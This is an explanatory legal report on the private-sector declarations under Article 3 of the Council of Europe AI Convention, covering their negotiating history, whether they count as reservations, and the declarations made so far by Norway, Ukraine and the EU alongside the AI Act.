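# Private-sector declarations under Article 3 of the Council of Europe AI Convention

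## What Article 3(1)(b) requires of states

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that draws up treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The Council is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU members belong to it. In May 2024 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the convention), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

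Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Argentina, took part in negotiating the convention and may sign it, as may the EU. Any other state can join later by invitation, according to a note from the Treaty Office of the Council of Europe (2025), but only once the convention is in force and only if every Party agrees. A Party is a state (or the EU) that has consented to be bound, normally by ratifying, and for which the convention is in force. A state that has only signed is a signatory. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and so far only the EU has ratified.

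Governments and businesses do not stand on the same footing in this treaty. Article 3 draws the line between them.

### Public authorities and everyone else

Article 3(1) covers activities in the lifecycle of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (convention reprinted in European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). A state's obligations depend on who carries out the activity.

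Under subparagraph (a), a Party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe (2024) published an Explanatory Report with the treaty to help readers understand it, though not as an authoritative interpretation. The report gives "public authority" a wide meaning that covers any public-law body, from a town council to a supranational institution, and any private person who exercises official powers. A company that works under contract for a public authority is acting on its behalf.

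Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private activity. If a ministry hires a private software firm to run the system that decides who receives welfare benefits, the firm's work for the ministry falls under (a). A bank that uses AI to score its own customers for loans falls under (b). If the same firm built the bank's scoring system, that work would also fall under (b), because the test is the activity and not the company's legal form.

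For private actors such as the bank, the state has a looser duty. It "shall address risks and impacts" arising from their AI activities in a manner that conforms with the object and purpose of the convention. No Party can decline this obligation. The Explanatory Report records the drafters' view that acknowledging the risks is not enough, because the reference to object and purpose brings in Article 1, which requires each Party to adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures. The drafters also thought that new legislation was not always necessary, and the minimum a state must do is disputed.

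Each Party must then declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing to fulfil its duty under Article 3(1)(b). Negotiators settled on this choice after failing to agree on whether the treaty should cover private companies in full.

Under the last sentence of subparagraph (b), a Party may not derogate from its existing international human rights obligations or limit how they apply, whichever route it takes. A state that belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights therefore keeps every duty it has under that treaty to protect people from private harm, and cannot use its declaration as an excuse. The sentence matters most for states that choose other appropriate measures, because Chapter VI already contains a similar safeguard for states that take the other route.

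### What direct application would apply

The five chapters are short and general. The drafters kept the principles general so that they could fit different legal systems and fast-changing technologies.

- Chapter II (Articles 4 and 5) contains the general obligations. A Party must have measures to keep AI activities consistent with its human rights obligations under international and domestic law. It must also seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges, and to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.
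- Chapter III (Articles 6 to 13) lists the principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Transparency includes ways of identifying AI-generated content. Safe innovation means controlled environments in which developers can test systems under a regulator's supervision, and the wording there is weak, since each Party is only "called upon" to enable them as appropriate.
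- Chapter IV (Articles 14 and 15) concerns remedies. People whose rights an AI system has violated must have accessible and effective remedies, to the extent that the state's international obligations already require them. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must see to it that someone documents the system, that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. People should also know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine.
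- Chapter V is a single article, Article 16, on managing risk. It requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A Party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. It need not impose one.
- Chapter VI (Articles 17 to 22) governs how Parties carry out the rest. They must do so without discrimination and take account of the needs of children and of persons with disabilities. The chapter also covers public consultation and digital skills, and it preserves existing rights and any wider protection a state wishes to give.

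The chapter on remedies would probably make the most visible difference to the bank's customers. Someone refused a loan could learn enough to challenge the refusal and would have an authority to complain to. These protections are conditional, and the Council of Europe notes that each Party judges for itself whether a system has a "significant" effect on human rights, and whether a decision relied on the system heavily enough to trigger the right to information.

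These duties fall on the state, not the bank, because nearly every article in the five chapters addresses "each Party", and companies cannot be Parties. A state that chooses direct application must have laws, regulators or other measures that make its banks and software firms behave as the chapters require. It can pass new laws or rely on old ones, because the usual formula is "adopt or maintain". An existing data protection or anti-discrimination statute may already cover much of what is required. The term "direct application" can mislead lawyers, who also call a treaty directly applicable when national courts can enforce it without further legislation, which Article 3 does not guarantee.

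### Activities outside both options

Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whatever it declares. This exemption applies to any kind of entity, so it can cover a private supplier to an intelligence service, but exempt activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It also covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

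Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the Convention's scope entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once systems are available for use, the Council of Europe expects them to comply in principle "including in regard to their design and development", so the expectation extends to work done before release.

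### Making and changing a declaration

A state submits its Article 3(1)(b) declaration to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe either when it signs the Convention or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, acceptance or approval. A state that joins by accession does not sign, so it can submit the declaration only when it deposits its instrument of accession.

A state may make its declaration when it signs or when it ratifies, so signing without one does not breach Article 3. The duty to declare also falls on "each Party", and a state that has only signed is not yet a Party. Article 3 has no default option for a state that ratifies without making a declaration. Such a state would fail in its duty to declare, and it would still have to address private-sector risks once the convention was in force for it.

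Parties may amend their declarations "at any time and in the same manner". The drafters expected movement in one direction, writing that states which did not choose direct application would develop their approaches as their regulation of the private sector evolved. But the text does not require this, and a state could equally start with direct application and later retreat to other appropriate measures.

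A treaty can be drafted to prevent this, but Article 3 has no provision that limits states to switching in one direction. The International Law Commission (2000), the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, gives an example of such a limit in a draft commentary on treaties that offer a choice. A 1949 labour convention made each state choose between abolishing fee-charging employment agencies in stages and only regulating them. A state that had chosen regulation could later switch to abolition, but the convention did not provide for a switch the other way.

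Article 36(e) requires the Secretary General to notify all members of the Council of Europe, the non-member states that helped to draft the convention, the EU, and any other signatory, Party or invited state of every declaration. They would therefore at least see if a Party retreated from an earlier declaration.

### Why a declaration is not a reservation

A state that wants to join a treaty but opt out of part of it usually makes a reservation. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one, which allows a federal state to adapt its obligations to the division of powers between its central government and its regions. If choosing other appropriate measures under Article 3 amounted to a reservation, the two articles would contradict each other.

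An Article 3(1)(b) statement may still be a reservation even though it is called a "declaration". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, 1972) defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing or joining a treaty and that "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" for that state. An Article 3(1)(b) declaration is unilateral, and a state makes it when signing or joining. Whether it is a reservation therefore depends on whether a state that chooses other appropriate measures is excluding or modifying the legal effect of any provision.

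Chapters II to VI apply to a private company, such as a bank, only if the state chooses to apply them directly. A state that chooses otherwise is therefore not removing obligations that already applied to the company. The state remains fully bound by its duty under Article 3(1)(b) to address risks from private-sector AI.

The International Law Commission's 2011 guide to practice, published in the *Reservations to Treaties* chapter of its report for that year, mostly supports this reading. Guideline 1.5.3, under a heading for statements "other than reservations", excludes from the guide any statement that states make under a clause "permitting them to choose between two or more provisions of the treaty". Article 3 does not fit this description exactly, because the alternative to Chapters II to VI is an open-ended set of national measures and not another set of treaty provisions. But the guideline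 also covers clauses under which a state accepts an obligation that the treaty does not otherwise impose, which fairly describes direct application. Guideline 1.5.2 also excludes statements about how a state intends to implement a treaty domestically, provided that they do not affect its obligations to other states.

Two other guidelines support the opposite conclusion. Under guideline 1.1.2, a state makes a reservation if it proposes to meet an obligation by means that differ from those the treaty imposes but that it considers equivalent. Taking "other appropriate measures" seems similar, but Article 3 itself offers both methods, whereas the state in guideline 1.1.2 substitutes its own method for the treaty's.

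Under Guideline 1.1.6, a statement is a reservation if the treaty expressly authorises states to exclude some of its provisions. According to the International Law Commission's draft commentary of 2000, a clause that obliges every state to choose does not produce reservations, unlike one that merely allows an exclusion, because making the choice is a condition of taking part in the treaty. Article 3 obliges every Party to choose, which suggests that its declarations are not reservations. The commentary offers only limited support for this reading because it is a draft, the final guideline has "permitting" where the draft had "requires", and the International Law Commission (2011) gives even its final commentaries less weight than the guidelines.

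The convention's text suggests that declarations under Article 3 are not reservations, because Article 36 lists them separately from reservations under Article 34 among the items to be notified. Under the International Law Commission's guideline 1.3.3, a statement is also presumed not to be a reservation where the treaty prohibits reservations.

That presumption fails if the statement purports to exclude or modify a provision. A government that declared it would rely on voluntary industry codes would be choosing a measure, perhaps a poor one. But if it declared that it would leave private-sector AI alone, it would be trying to remove the duty in Article 3(1)(b), and Article 34 would forbid that whatever the statement was called.

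## Whether to cover private companies: the positions in the negotiations

The first published draft of the scope article, in January 2023, covered both public and private actors. By the end of that year the negotiators were considering three rival versions, and delegations were still arguing about whether to cover companies when the final week of talks opened in March 2024.

### The committee and its instructions

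The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) negotiated the convention between 2022 and 2024 under a Swiss chair, Ambassador Thomas Schneider. The 46 member states had votes, while 11 non-member states took part without one. The European Commission represented the EU. Australia became an observer in December 2023, three months before the talks ended. According to the Council of Europe, 68 civil society and industry representatives also attended as observers.

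The Committee of Ministers had asked the CAI for a "binding legal instrument of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. It also wanted general common principles that were conducive to innovation. A June 2022 decision added that non-member states should be able to take part. The decision is reprinted in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that campaigned on the treaty throughout. Both camps could find support in these instructions, because a treaty that covered every company would be transversal but might drive away non-members.

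The negotiations had many observers, but governments moved the drafting into a closed group of potential signatories. In January 2023, CAIDP and other organisations protested at their exclusion. A Euractiv report, *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), traced the closed meetings to a request from the United States and said that governments did not want their positions known. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based on interviews with participants, Hoxtell (2025) reports a more favourable account from officials, who said the closed group saved time and let states speak candidly after a series of leaks. The official meeting reports for the last two sessions do not attribute positions on companies to any delegation, so the evidence on who wanted what comes mainly from the press and later interviews.

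### From one rule to three options

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), which the Chair prepared with the secretariat, applied to activities involving AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", but the duties varied. When a public authority used AI to help make decisions, the state had to ensure that the use was fully compatible with its human rights obligations. When AI was used for services in essential areas such as health, housing, employment and finance, the state had to ensure that the use was compatible with existing law "insofar as these require relevant public and private actors to respect human rights".

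The treaty would therefore have covered a bank that scored loan applicants. But in a country whose law placed few human rights duties on banks, that article would have added little. The draft's general principles and its right to human review of AI decisions would have applied whether a bank or a ministry ran the system.

According to Euractiv, the United States pushed for a narrower scope "as of day one" and, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, wanted to leave the private sector out. At a plenary session around the start of June 2023, it refined the proposal so that a Party could, on signing, on ratifying or at any later time, "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI used by or on behalf of the state. Companies would stay outside the treaty unless their own government opted to include them. Treaties more often let states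 declare what they are leaving out, and Euractiv pointed out that the American design would spare governments the embarrassment of doing so publicly.

The Chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)*, left open whether to cover private companies. Its scope article covered all systems with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and mentioned neither public nor private actors. Read literally, that included companies, but the article was the Chair's own proposal and the committee had not yet discussed it.

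On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe published the outcome of the second reading, with three options for the scope article:

- Option A kept the July approach, with a single scope and no mention of who runs the system.
- Option B applied the convention to public authorities and entities acting on their behalf. For private entities, each Party would undertake "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
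- Option C kept everyone in scope but graded the duties. A Party would take all appropriate measures, including legislation, to make public authorities comply. For private entities it would "take steps to address progressively risks and impacts".

The draft does not identify which delegations backed each option. Three months before the negotiations ended, none of the three options for the scope article included a declaration, which became central to the final clause, although the United States had proposed a version of it six months earlier.

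### Opt-in against opt-out

Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that in January 2024 the Commission prepared to resist the American plan. The EU proposed a text with no default exemption for companies, according to *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Commission also offered an opt-out, under which the treaty would apply to companies by default but a state could exempt itself. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes in the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* that this opt-out would have been time-limited and covered only certain obligations.

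The plenary of 23 to 26 January did not resolve the matter. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, by the law firm Akin. The official record, the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024), is much less specific, listing the scope for "both public and private actors" among the subjects on which delegations asked questions and made proposals.

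Accounts differ slightly on who belonged to the American-led group. Euractiv's June 2023 report includes Israel but not Japan, Hoxtell includes Japan but not Israel, and Akin and CADE include both. Some of these accounts also wrongly call the United Kingdom an observer; it is a member of the Council of Europe and was the only government in the group with a vote.

Not all EU member states supported the Commission's harder line. CADE reports that Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary supported a limited scope to win wider acceptance. Hoxtell and Squire Patton Boggs add Romania and say instead that these governments preferred a treaty with many signatories to an ambitious one with few. The second description seems safer, because a government can want the United States to join without wanting companies left out. It also fits what Spain's head of delegation, Mario Hernández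 Ramos, told a public panel recorded in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy* (2024). According to the automatic transcript, he said "We wanted to be a little bit more ambitious" on rights, but had to give up some aims.

### The case for covering companies equally

Supporters of equal coverage based their case on where the risks arise. Hoxtell quotes Karine Caunes, who heads CAIDP's European branch, as arguing that companies, through the AI they build and use, create most of the dangers the treaty was meant to address. If she is right, a treaty that covered only governments would leave out most of those dangers. A bank's customers can suffer the same discrimination as people who apply for welfare, but such a treaty would help only the welfare applicants.

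In January 2024, hundreds of experts signed a letter organised by CAIDP that urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights", according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. A second letter, the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), followed on 5 March, a week before the last session. It warned that letting states leave out companies, "including Big Tech", would give them "a blank check", and asked governments "to cover equally the public and private sectors". More than 90 organisations backed the call, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI*. They included Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union.

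The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's watchdog for its own institutions, made a more legal argument on 11 March. Its staff were part of the EU delegation to the talks. The EDPS (2024) noted that the ministers had asked for a "transversal" instrument and concluded that limiting the scope to public authorities, or entities acting for them, "would contradict the overall policy objective of the Framework Convention". It also wanted a level playing field for AI developers and users in Europe and beyond, which is hard to achieve if each state decides whether its companies are covered.

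The argument from the mandate is strong against the original American position but weaker against the clause the CAI later approved, because that clause gives every state a duty concerning private actors. The word "transversal" also leaves open whether the duty must be the same for a company as for a ministry.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is made up of members of national parliaments, objected to this difference. It gave its opinion by unanimous vote on 18 April 2024, after the CAI had finished the text and before ministers adopted it. PACE noted that many AI systems come from private developers and that "introducing a differentiated approach for the private sector creates a significant loophole". According to CAIDP, the Assembly had already declared in 2020 that soft law and self-regulation, the main alternative to binding rules, had "proven so far not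 sufficient".

### The case for leaving the choice to states

Defenders of letting each country choose how to cover private companies pointed to differences between legal systems. In its announcement of the treaty's adoption, which CAIDP reprints, the Council of Europe called the two options "necessary because of the differences in legal systems around the world". Human rights law developed mainly to restrain governments, and countries differ on whether a person can invoke the same rights against a company or must rely on ordinary statutes about employment, consumer credit or discrimination. Where people must rely on ordinary statutes, a government may hesitate to promise that companies will meet a list of human rights principles.

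This explains why states wanted freedom to choose how to implement the convention. It does less to explain why they needed freedom to leave the principles aside, since a state that applies the principles directly can also use its existing statutes. The argument from voluntary and sectoral rules has the same weakness, because the Council of Europe accepts "co-regulation and industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation" as possible ways to carry out the convention, whichever option a state declares. In a 2021 consultation, before the CAI existed, some respondents had gone further and argued that self-regulation could replace binding measures altogether.

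Domestic politics probably mattered more to the US government. American officials told Hoxtell that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI and for companies working for public agencies. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. A treaty covering private companies would have required more than the administration could deliver with its existing powers.

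Other governments were also negotiating before they had national laws on AI. Canada's head of delegation, David Fairchild, told the EuroDIG panel that treaties normally raise existing national laws to a higher level, but that most countries had no AI laws to start from. Canada was still trying to pass its own. Hernández Ramos recalled that many governments opposed adopting a binding international rule before a national one, and that a specific text would have been "very difficult to sell" at home. Both men were discussing more than the private-sector clause, but their point applies especially to it.

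The argument that seems to have prevailed was for wide participation. Schneider told the same panel that a global reach mattered because most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, or outside Europe. A strict treaty without the United States would have left out the country where the largest AI companies are based. Fairchild saw it as Canada's job to keep the text applicable to as many states as possible, and he told the panel that "a European body of law is not interesting to Canada". He answered that "a half loaf is better than no loaf" when Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty added if states could fall back on company self-regulation.

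Euractiv suggested a less principled motive for the secretariat's patience with the Americans, citing an anonymous source who thought the Council of Europe might be hoping for US money to promote the treaty, like the money it receives for its cybercrime convention. No second source supports this.

The concession made little difference within the EU, because the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, would bind companies there whatever the convention contained. Hernández Ramos said that the 27 had "no problems" with the private sector and that the open question was what countries outside the EU would do. He thought it better to have a general agreement and trust those countries to regulate than to have nothing. All five governments in the American-led group later signed the convention.

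Hoxtell found that industry representatives said little in the talks because American firms did not expect the treaty to lead to new rules for them and European firms would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. The representatives' attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

### What each side gained and gave up

According to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*, the Commission and the US delegation settled the scope largely between themselves, with a late-evening plenary on the contentious points. The CAI approved the text at its session of 11 to 14 March 2024. The clause it sent to ministers, printed in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), matches neither of the designs the two sides had proposed.

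| Design | Position of private companies by default | Role of the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| US opt-in | Outside the convention | Optional, to bring companies in |
| EU opt-out | Inside the convention | Optional, to take companies out |
| Final clause | The state must address the risks they create | Compulsory, to choose between direct application and other appropriate measures |

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, and the National Law Review article agrees. This is correct for Chapters II to VI, since the Commission's default coverage and its time limit were both dropped.

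But the United States did not get a treaty limited to the public sector. Its 2023 proposal would have let a government avoid any obligation regarding private companies by staying silent, whereas the final clause places some obligation on every Party. The final wording is close to Option C of the December draft, though stricter in one way and looser in another. It drops the word "progressively", so a state can no longer claim that the text itself allows it to take its time. But it requires a state to act in line with the convention's "object and purpose", where Option C had referred to the convention's requirements.

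Hoxtell reports that the Commission secured the compulsory declaration. The requirement removes part of what had made the opt-in attractive, since a government can no longer avoid the subject. But a state can announce "other appropriate measures" without saying that it exempts its companies, which Hoxtell thinks made the text easier for the United States to sign. Article 24 also requires each Party to report, within two years of joining, on what it has done about both private and public actors.

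The roles were reversed on national security uses of AI, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on such uses. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree, and the Americans gave way.

Civil society groups won some points, including the provisions on assessing risks and impacts in Article 16, but lost on equal coverage. When the CAI approved the text, the European network of national human rights institutions recorded its concerns about the contents and the procedure, and CAIDP joined the statement, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May with the two options intact. In *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) complained that ministers had "blatantly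 ignored" the calls to avoid a double standard for the public and private sectors.

The Assembly had prepared for this outcome in its April opinion, which called on all Council of Europe members to choose to apply the convention in full to private actors when they ratified it. The rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, wrote in the committee's report that she expected the reporting duty and peer pressure to bring progress over time (Ævarsdóttir, 2024).

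## The declarations recorded so far

The Dutch government's treaty database listed three Article 3(1)(b) declarations on 23 October 2026. Norway chose direct application when it signed the convention, Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, and the EU chose direct application through its AI Act. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, only Norway is on record as having done what the Parliamentary Assembly asked.

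### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the other is the EU. Of the Council of Europe members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

The EU was the first to ratify the convention, depositing its instrument on 15 May 2026 during a Committee of Ministers session in Chișinău. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), a monthly list of treaty actions. The convention now has two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. The September list and the November list, which runs to 9 November, show no other action on the convention.

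The October list records Bosnia's ratification but gives no declarations, so it does not show which option Bosnia chose, or whether it chose one. According to the Dutch database's log of changes, Bosnia attached nothing when it signed on 9 December 2025, so Article 3 required a declaration with the instrument of ratification. Bosnia's choice matters more than the country's size suggests because it is the first state to ratify.

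| | Norway | Ukraine | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| Stage | Signature | Signature | Ratification |
| Choice | Direct application | Other appropriate measures | Direct application |
| Means named | None | None | The AI Act; other EU law "may also apply" |
| Private activities covered | All | All | Placing on the market, making available and using AI in the EU |

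### Norway and Ukraine

Norway promised in a single sentence to apply the "principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It took this wording almost unchanged from Article 3 and added no conditions. The commitment therefore covers the whole lifecycle of a system, and it includes Norwegian companies that develop AI for customers abroad as well as those that use it at home.

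Norway gave no reasons in its declaration and did not name a law or a regulator, so a Norwegian bank's customers could not learn from it how to contest a refused loan. Article 3 does not require that detail. Norway's membership of the European Economic Area, through which it adopts much of the EU's single-market law, was probably a consideration. A government that expects to adopt rules like those in the AI Act anyway loses little by choosing direct application. But this is an inference from Norway's position, and the same reasoning would apply to Iceland and Liechtenstein, which signed without making a declaration.

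Ukraine's declaration is longer but commits it to less. Ukraine says it "shall take other appropriate measures" for private entities not covered by subparagraph (a), to fulfil its duty under subparagraph (b) in line with the convention's object and purpose. Everything after "measures" repeats the treaty. Ukraine did not say whether these measures would be legislation, guidance to companies or voluntary codes, and it set no timetable.

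Article 3 requires each Party to "specify" in its declaration how it intends to meet the duty (Council of the European Union, 2024). Choosing one of the two ways the clause offers is arguably enough, although "specify" could also be read as requiring some description of the measures. Norway's declaration is no more detailed than Ukraine's, but a reader can find out what Norway has promised from Chapters II to VI and has no equivalent source for Ukraine.

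Ukraine repeated the duty to address private-sector risks and claimed no exemption from it, so its statement does not breach the ban on reservations. A separate declaration in the same document excludes the territory under Russian occupation from the whole convention until Ukraine regains control of its borders and restores constitutional order there. That exclusion applies to both ministries and companies and does not affect the choice under Article 3.

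Ukraine is also a candidate for EU membership and must align its law with EU law before joining. If it adopts the substance of the AI Act during that process, its declaration will describe weaker obligations than its companies actually have. Ukraine could then amend the declaration but would not have to.

### Whether Norway and Ukraine must declare again

Neither country has ratified. Under Article 23(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that makes a reservation when signing must formally confirm it when ratifying, and the reservation then counts as made on the date of confirmation. The provision is reprinted in *Article 23 Procedure regarding reservations*, a chapter of the commentary edited by Olivier Corten and Pierre Klein.

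The better view is that declarations under Article 3 are not reservations, in which case this rule does not apply to them. Even if they are reservations, Norway's and Ukraine's declarations would probably stand without confirmation. The International Law Commission's 2011 guide does not require confirmation where a treaty expressly allows a reservation at signature, and Article 3 expressly allows declarations at signature without requiring them to be repeated.

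The Council of Europe's Treaty Office has warned states planning to accede that, "for reasons of legal certainty", they cannot make reservations after depositing their instruments. A Party can, however, amend an Article 3(1)(b) declaration at any time.

Norway and Ukraine can most likely ratify without mentioning companies again, and their existing declarations will stand. A careful foreign ministry might still repeat the text, since one added sentence would remove any doubt.

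### The wording of the EU's declaration

The EU signed the convention on the opening day without a declaration and made one 20 months later. The European Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025. By 22 July, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments and is separate from the Council of Europe, had a text of the declaration. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Its resolution attached no conditions and did not discuss the private-sector clause. The Council of the European Union approved the treaty on 21 April, and the EU deposited the declaration in May with the July wording unchanged.

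In that declaration, the EU promises to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It will do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act. The EU adds that its other laws may also apply to these activities and "contribute to" carrying out the convention.

The EU's list of activities is narrower than the convention's, because it starts when a product reaches the market, while Article 3 covers the whole lifecycle. The difference is usually small, because the AI Act also covers development by requiring a company to manage a high-risk system's risks and check its training data before selling it. But there is a gap when a company develops a system in the EU and sells it only elsewhere, since that work falls outside the declaration. The EU would still have the basic duty to address the risks of that work, but it has not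 indicated how. Norway's declaration does not have this gap.

The wording also changed between the Commission's draft and the Council's text. In the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the draft declaration covers private actors "placing on the market, putting into service, and using" AI. The Council of the European Union's *Declarations of the European Union* (2025) replaces "putting into service" with "making available". Under the AI Act, making a system available means supplying it commercially on the EU market, which covers importers and distributors. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a user for first use, or starting to use one's own.

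A bank that builds its own loan-scoring system and never sells it, for example, puts the system into service but does not place it on the market or make it available to anyone. The EU's commitment would have covered the bank as the supplier of its own system under the Commission's formula, but covers it only as a user under the final one. The bank's duties under the AI Act are the same either way, since a declaration to the Council of Europe cannot amend an EU regulation. The Council gave no reason for the change in either of its published texts. The memorandum paraphrases the draft, so the difference is not a firm basis for conclusions.

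A second change, which may matter more, concerns EU law other than the AI Act. The Commission described a commitment to apply the convention "through the AI Act and other relevant Union acquis", meaning the existing body of EU law. In the final declaration, the AI Act is the only definite means, and the rest of EU law "may" help. Under the Council's decision approving the treaty, however, the EU is to implement the convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law, where applicable. That decision governs the EU's institutions and members, but other Parties will look to the declaration, in which the EU makes a weaker commitment to use the rest of its law.

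### How far the AI Act covers Chapters II to VI

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as manipulative systems that cause significant harm. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which it identifies mostly by listing uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. It also requires disclosure for chatbots and AI-generated content, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Most other systems face few specific requirements.

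The Commission found that the Act closely matches the convention. Both texts take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, and both set duties according to risk. The Commission also found that the Act has provisions similar to the convention's on transparency, risk management, remedies and controlled testing. The Act's list of banned practices corresponds to the convention's provision on considering prohibitions.

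The Act fits the case of the bank's customers well, because it includes credit scoring on its high-risk list and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on systems on that list.

Once a Party applies Chapters II to VI of the convention to companies, they cover any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whereas the Act's heavier duties for high-risk AI depend on whether a use is listed. For example, the list does not include a private landlord's use of AI to rank prospective tenants by something other than creditworthiness, so those duties would not apply. The convention's principle of equality would apply, because the ranking could easily lead to discrimination.

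Other EU law fills part of this gap. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) lists the relevant laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, product liability rules and two directives against discrimination. One of these, the Race Equality Directive of 2000, covers housing and would help a tenant whom the landlord's system marked down for ethnic origin, but not for age or disability. The Commission wrote that the AI Act covers the convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent". That is enough for its legal argument about the EU's powers, but a Party that declares direct application has promised to apply every principle and obligation.

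### The postponed duties

Much of the AI Act's match with the convention depends on the high-risk duties, which have not started. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

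In May 2026 the EU named the AI Act as its means of applying the convention, and ten weeks later it postponed the most relevant part of the Act. The delay does not breach the convention, which is not in force. If the convention enters into force before December 2027, the EU will be bound by Chapters II to VI in full before the duties meant to implement them apply to the bank in the example. The bank's customers would have to rely mainly on data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and on anti-discrimination law.

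The safer reading of the EU's declaration is that the EU must make up any shortfall from other law until the AI Act's postponed duties apply. The EU could argue that it promised only what the Act provides, on the Act's own timetable. The phrase "through the implementation of" gives that argument some support, and other Parties could see from it which law the EU meant. But the EU promised to apply "the principles and obligations" of the convention, and the Act is its way of doing so. A Party cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse falling short of a treaty. A declaration that reduced Chapters II to VI to whatever the Act required would also begin to look like the kind of reservation that Article 34 forbids.

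### One declaration for 27 states

No EU member state has signed the convention, and none will make a declaration under the present arrangement. The EU has exclusive power to conclude a treaty that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. The Council of the EU found that the convention overlaps with the AI Act enough to meet this test, and that "only the Union should become a party". The Assembly's appeal to every Council of Europe member therefore has no practical use for 27 of the 46, which cannot make their own declarations to go further than the EU's, or less far.

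The arrangement could still fail because of a dispute over votes. The Conference of the Parties, which will review how the convention works, must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state, but any other Party could block consensus by objecting. In its decision, the Council calls on the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU if it doesn't get those votes. Each member state that joined would then have to make its own declaration, because Article 3 requires one from "each Party". The EU would have to empower them to join, so it could presumably insist that their declarations match its own.

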